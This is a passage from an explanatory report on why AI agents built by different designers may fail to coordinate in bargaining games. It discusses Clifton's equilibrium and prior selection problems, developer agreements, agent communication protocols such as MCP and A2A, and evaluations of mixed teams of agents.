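Player 2 never gains or loses from this arrangement, so it has little reason to sign. In experiments with randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments made improvements much more common and larger. Payments also tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to use, because money can move the gains from one player to the other.

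The same paper describes how both players can gain by selling their losses to an outsider. The players promise to meet at Bach whatever the tokens are, which yields 5 in total, and to make payments that leave each with what the tokens would have given it. They sell a security that pays its holder the surplus, which is 0 if both tokens are Bach, 1 if both are Stravinsky and 5 if they differ. A buyer who expected the players to use the mixed equilibrium of a single round would value the security at 3, and splitting that price would give each player an extra 1.5.

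The players receive the price whatever happens, so it does not affect which token they should choose. But they must commit to their tokens only after the sale, since otherwise they could raise the price by making a clash more likely. The buyer must also have no influence over their play, and the players must not learn about each other's plans from the price. The sale requires payoffs that can be transferred with money and someone to enforce the contract.

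Without payments or a way to verify how the partner sets its demands, designers in the running example can make a clash less harmful or leave the incentives to insist unchanged, but they can't do both. An agent's record might help a little. If the agent demanded no more from partners that renegotiate than from those known to refuse, that would be some evidence of participation independence, but it wouldn't show what the designer would have demanded if nobody had ever offered a fallback.

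## Agreement between designers before deployment

Nearly every remedy so far requires both designers to build in the same detail, such as a public coin, a selection function or a six-round fallback pattern. Agents without a shared detail may fail to settle on one during play, so it would help if their designers agreed on one beforehand.

### Choosing an agent as a move in a game

Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, models the choice of agents as a game in which each designer makes a single move. The designers simultaneously choose learning algorithms, each of which determines its agent's next action from everything the agent has observed so far. The agents then act for their designers forever, and each designer's payoff is what it gets in the long run. Clifton calls this the *learning game*, and a Nash equilibrium of it a *learning equilibrium*.

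Clifton assumes that each agent pursues exactly what its designer values, so any failure comes from how the agents interact. Ideally, the two agents would maximise a welfare function that both designers accept and would also form a learning equilibrium, so that neither designer has a reason to break the agreement.

Suppose the designers in the running game can each deploy an agent that aims for the Nash target or one that aims for the egalitarian target. Both kinds punish forever by repeating a single action. The learning game is then:

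| | Player 2's designer deploys a Nash agent | Player 2's designer deploys an egalitarian agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1's designer deploys a Nash agent** | 3, 1.5 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1's designer deploys an egalitarian agent** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is another game of Bach or Stravinsky. It has two equilibria in which neither designer randomises, and each designer prefers a different one. But the designers move only once, so they can't take turns. If they play this table's mixed equilibrium, their agents clash with probability 18/35, slightly more than half, and a clash never ends.

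A designer who tests an agent against copies of itself sees only payoffs of (3, 1.5) or (2, 2), because the zeros appear only in cross-play. Researchers had already warned that an agent trained in self-play may fail with people because people don't play equilibrium strategies. Clifton points out that two agents can also fail when both play equilibrium strategies, if those strategies come from different equilibria.

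In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to move right for emergency vehicles, following US driving rules, and another to move left, following Indian ones. In simulated traffic, the two specialised models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 cases, compared with 2 of 40 for the original models. Each convention works well on its own roads, and neither driver has a reason to prefer one side, so this is a pure coordination problem with no dispute about fairness.

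People who grew up in different societies may have a similar difficulty. Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, cites research on the ultimatum game in which the average offer among Western students was usually 42–48%, while averages in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. A review he quotes found that, in most studies, people cooperated less with players from other cultures than with players from their own. Torges considers this weak evidence because distrust of strangers could also explain it.

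### Why a shared welfare function is not enough

Even if the designers agree on the Nash rule and a disagreement point of (0, 0), their agents may fail to cooperate. Many different pairs of agents maximise the same welfare function, and an agent from one pair may not cooperate successfully with an agent from another. Clifton calls this the *equilibrium selection problem*. In the simplest case, two agents alternate in opposite order and so never coordinate.

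The punishments also have to match. Suppose both agents alternate with Bach first, and both start punishing after any missed meeting. Player 1's agent punishes for one round and then resumes its schedule, while player 2's agent repeats S forever. They average (3, 1.5) until one of them makes a mistake. After that, player 2 never plays B again, and player 1 keeps returning to Bach rounds that player 2 won't join. Each averages 2/3 from then on. If both had used the one-round punishment, they would have lost only two rounds. Tests in which neither agent makes a mistake would not reveal the mismatch.

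Agents may also start with different *priors*, the probabilities they assign before seeing any evidence. Priors matter when a partner has private information, for example about its payoffs or commitments. The standard theory of such games assumes that all players share a prior, but designers working separately have no reason to give their agents the same one. Clifton calls this the *prior selection problem* and illustrates it with an example of a threat.

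One agent, Threatener, demands resources from another, Target, and threatens to punish it severely if it refuses. Threatener may be able to bind itself to carry out the threat, or it may be bluffing. Let p be the probability Target assigns to Threatener being able to bind itself, and let p′ be Threatener's estimate of p. Target loses an amount g if it gives in, and a larger amount c if the threat is carried out. It loses nothing if it refuses a bluff.

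1. Target gives in if g is less than pc, which means that p is above g/c.
2. Threatener expects Target to give in if p′ is above g/c. If it can bind itself, it then does so.
3. Threatener therefore carries out the threat whenever **p < g/c < p′**.

For example, if Target loses 2 by giving in and 10 if the threat is carried out, then g/c is 0.2. If Threatener believes that p is 0.3 but it is really 0.1, Threatener commits to the threat, Target refuses, and both get their worst outcome. A shared prior prevents this. If both numbers are 0.1, Threatener never makes the threat. If both are 0.3, Target gives in, so a shared prior doesn't protect Target from extortion.

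The same thing can happen in the running example, even when the agents know each other's payoffs exactly. Suppose player 1's agent announces that it will play Bach forever. Player 2 gets 1 by giving in. If it refuses, it gets 0 if player 1 is committed and 2 if player 1 is bluffing and backs down. Player 2 should refuse if it thinks a real commitment is less than 50% likely. If player 1 overestimates how convincing player 2 will find the announcement, player 1 can commit while player 2 refuses, and they never meet.

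Averaging the agents' stated beliefs is an unsafe way to create a common prior, because Target would gain by understating its belief in the threat. Clifton suggests that the designers instead agree on a formula that measures how well a probability fits the evidence both agents have seen. The agents would then use whichever probability fits best. He leaves open how agents should decide when to use such a procedure, and notes that they might even disagree about which game they are playing.

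### How much the designers have to agree on

Clifton's post offers three options, which require different amounts of agreement:

| Option | What the designers have to settle | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Build one joint agent | How the agent weighs their interests, and who controls it | The designers may fall out over control, but no separate agents are left to clash |
| Build a matched pair of agents | The welfare function, schedule, punishments and priors | One designer may deploy a different agent, or the agents may meet a situation the agreement doesn't cover |
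| Share a procedure for high-stakes encounters | How to rank proposals, punish breaches and form beliefs in those encounters | Agents may still clash over smaller matters, or disagree about when the procedure applies |

In the running example, a joint agent would send both people to the same concert. A matched pair would alternate in the agreed order. With an emergency procedure, the agents could follow their own rules at first and switch to alternation after missing three meetings in a row.

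That last agreement is the least demanding, but it would change how the agents bargain beforehand. At γ = 0.96, three missed rounds would lower each player's payoff by about 12% compared with alternating from the start. Player 1 would still average about 2.67 by holding out until the procedure takes over, compared with 2 by accepting Stravinsky every time. Player 1 would therefore have a reason to trigger the procedure, even if the designers intended it only for emergencies.

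Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on the post that designers able to coordinate so fully could just deploy one agent. Even if they had to deploy two, he argued, they could eliminate both problems by matching the agents' priors and equilibria exactly. He thinks the problems arise only because an agent doesn't know who its partner is.

Clifton had already granted in his post that a single agent would avoid the problem of enforcement. He was unsure how likely designers were to build one, so he also wanted options that need less cooperation. He also approved a revised summary by Shah, in which the designers agree on a welfare function and on the right to punish departures from it, then build their agents separately. Both selection problems remain in that case. Another commenter added that designers may be able to settle only a few of the many situations their agents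 will face, and that having several agents avoids a single point of failure and a concentration of power.

Shah's objection is strongest against the matched pair, which requires nearly as much agreement as a joint agent and can go wrong in more ways. It is weaker against a common procedure, which designers could adopt while keeping the rest of their agents secret. Shah and Clifton also disagreed about how to study the problem. Shah worried that thinking in terms of priors and equilibria encourages solutions that work only for ideal agents. Clifton replied that the formal treatment is useful partly because it shows that formalising the problem does not remove it.

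### Obstacles to agreement between developers

Torges argues that more capable AI systems could not settle the dispute later through greater intelligence alone, because they would then disagree about how to settle it, as in meta-bargaining. Training may also have fixed their preferences by then.

Present-day developers have the advantage of knowing less about who will gain. Suppose a designer thinks its agent will be player 1 with probability r, and that the other designer's agent will take the remaining role. Always choosing Bach is then worth 4r + (1 − r) = 1 + 3r to the first designer, and always choosing Stravinsky is worth 2. The first designer prefers Bach if r is above 1/3, and by the same calculation the second prefers it if r is below 2/3. Between these values, both designers prefer Bach. It is the least equal target, but neither designer knows who will get the smaller share.

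This works only while the designers don't know their roles. A company that builds agents for sellers knows its agents will be selling. Outside the range from 1/3 to 2/3, the original dispute returns.

Torges also models the developers' choice as a game of Bach or Stravinsky. As with the commitments discussed earlier, the second developer to deploy does best by adapting to the first, but in a close race both may commit too soon. If they keep releasing new versions, each may tolerate some failures in the hope that the other will give way. Coordination is nearly guaranteed only when one developer is clearly ahead.

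Torges prefers a joint system in principle, because it leaves no separate systems to bargain with each other and is harder for a developer to abandon. But he suspects that developers would choose compatible systems instead, because merging teams and governing a joint system would be difficult. Compatible features need little enforcement, since a developer that departs from them hurts itself too. He knows of no case of actors merging their projects to solve this kind of coordination problem, and says they usually agree on a standard.

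It is less clear what such a standard would contain. A modern AI system's priors and bargaining rules may exist only implicitly in a trained network, so developers can't just copy them into a contract. Torges suggests that they could instead agree on rewards and training environments, instructions for the people who give feedback, written guidelines for high-stakes negotiations, or a separate bargaining module. Even identical training may not be enough, because separate runs of the same LOLA program settled on different patterns.

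Developers would therefore need to test their agents against each other. Torges proposes tournaments between laboratories, either during training or before deployment. Regulators could also require every new system to interact with existing ones in a closed environment. That would encourage newcomers to adapt, but it would reward whoever deployed first and might speed up the race to deploy. Standards bodies could help developers trade a concession on one issue for a gain on another. Torges leaves open how much of this coordination antitrust law would allow.

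Hammond and colleagues are more doubtful about agreements that constrain an agent's internal design. They argue that requiring every agent to use the same learning algorithm is unlikely to help when private, self-interested actors build their agents independently. They add that commercial secrecy could prevent even joint safety tests, and suggest that governments help arrange these tests through AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

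### Standards for agent communication

By 2026, developers had agreed on a good deal about how agents exchange messages. The two main standards are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI systems with tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A). According to the Agentic AI Foundation, A2A standardises tasks, messages, the products of tasks, and a card that describes an agent. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists negotiation among its goals, but uses the word to mean choosing between text, files and structured data.

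Other work on standards has similar priorities. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* describes the July 2026 version of MCP, which mainly changes how servers handle connections, extensions and discovery. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), written for the US standards agency NIST, covers how to identify agents and control what they may do. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) lists identity, authorisation and discovery among the main subjects of current work. In December 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI were forming an alliance to help users move data between agents, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng) (*英伟达、微软、OpenAI组建AI智能体联盟，推动跨平台数据互通*, 2026).

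In *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, Kang and Diponegoro (2026) checked five protocols for features a group of agents would need to make decisions together. None had rules for voting, for recording dissent or for referring a decision to a human. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol came closest to supporting bargaining, with standard messages for proposing, accepting, rejecting and countering an offer. Two agents in the running game could use these messages to propose (3, 1.5) and (2, 2), reject each other's proposals, and still go to different concerts.

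Two other papers describe the same gap. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) uses A2A to carry negotiation and conflict resolution, but notes that the A2A specification does not define them. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports finding no earlier work that checks whether negotiations over MCP and A2A are strategically sound, and proposes measuring agents against a known optimum. Designers with different fairness rules would first have to agree on which optimum to use.

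A2A is also designed for agents that can't see each other's memory, tools or plans. This protects companies' secrets, but the renegotiation programs described earlier can't rely on A2A alone because they have to read each other's code.

PYMNTS's *AI Standards Push Can Borrow From the Payments Playbook* (2026) suggests that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI may agree that powerful models need shared safety standards, and argues that broad aims become useful only when turned into defined requirements with common tests. For bargaining, developers would have to turn "avoid destructive conflict" into a specific rule, disagreement point, schedule and punishment, and add a test that uses other developers' agents.

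### Evaluations across developers

Hammond and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that developers build and test AI systems "in isolation". That has become less true, as the comparisons of mixed pairs by Yao and colleagues and by Affonso show, but tests against copies remain common. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), for example, ten agents running on the same model work together. Groups of OpenAI's o3-mini agents achieved 50% of the best possible result, while groups of the more capable o3 achieved only 17%.

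*CoopEval* (2026) tests every pairing of its models. In ordinary social dilemmas, where each player gains by defecting against a cooperative partner, all the models defected throughout. Mechanisms designed to support cooperation helped, but some worked far better than others in mixed groups. These results show whether models cooperate at all, not how they choose between competing fair outcomes.

Mixed teams have done better when they share a goal. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) combined Grok 3 Mini with o4-mini in Hanabi, a card game in which all players share one score. The models averaged 14.9 and 11.3 points when playing with copies of themselves. Mixed teams scored between the two, whereas agents trained by reinforcement learning often do much worse with unfamiliar partners. The evidence is preliminary, and players who share a score don't have to agree on how to divide it.

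None of these protocols or evaluations specifies a fairness rule, or what an agent should do when its partner follows a different one. Hammond and colleagues discuss bargaining rules as a way to choose between equilibria, but they treat the choice as an open research question and note that the idea of always finding the "right" equilibrium is contentious.

Developers may already be able to add such a rule through A2A, which allows extensions with new data and new sequences of states. They could write an extension in which each agent announces the bargaining rules it accepts, its disagreement point, its schedule and its fallback. This would let agents from different companies detect a mismatch before the first round, but it would not remove the incentive, described earlier, to announce only one's favourite rule. Kang and Diponegoro found that nobody had yet proposed an A2A extension for any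 kind of collective decision.
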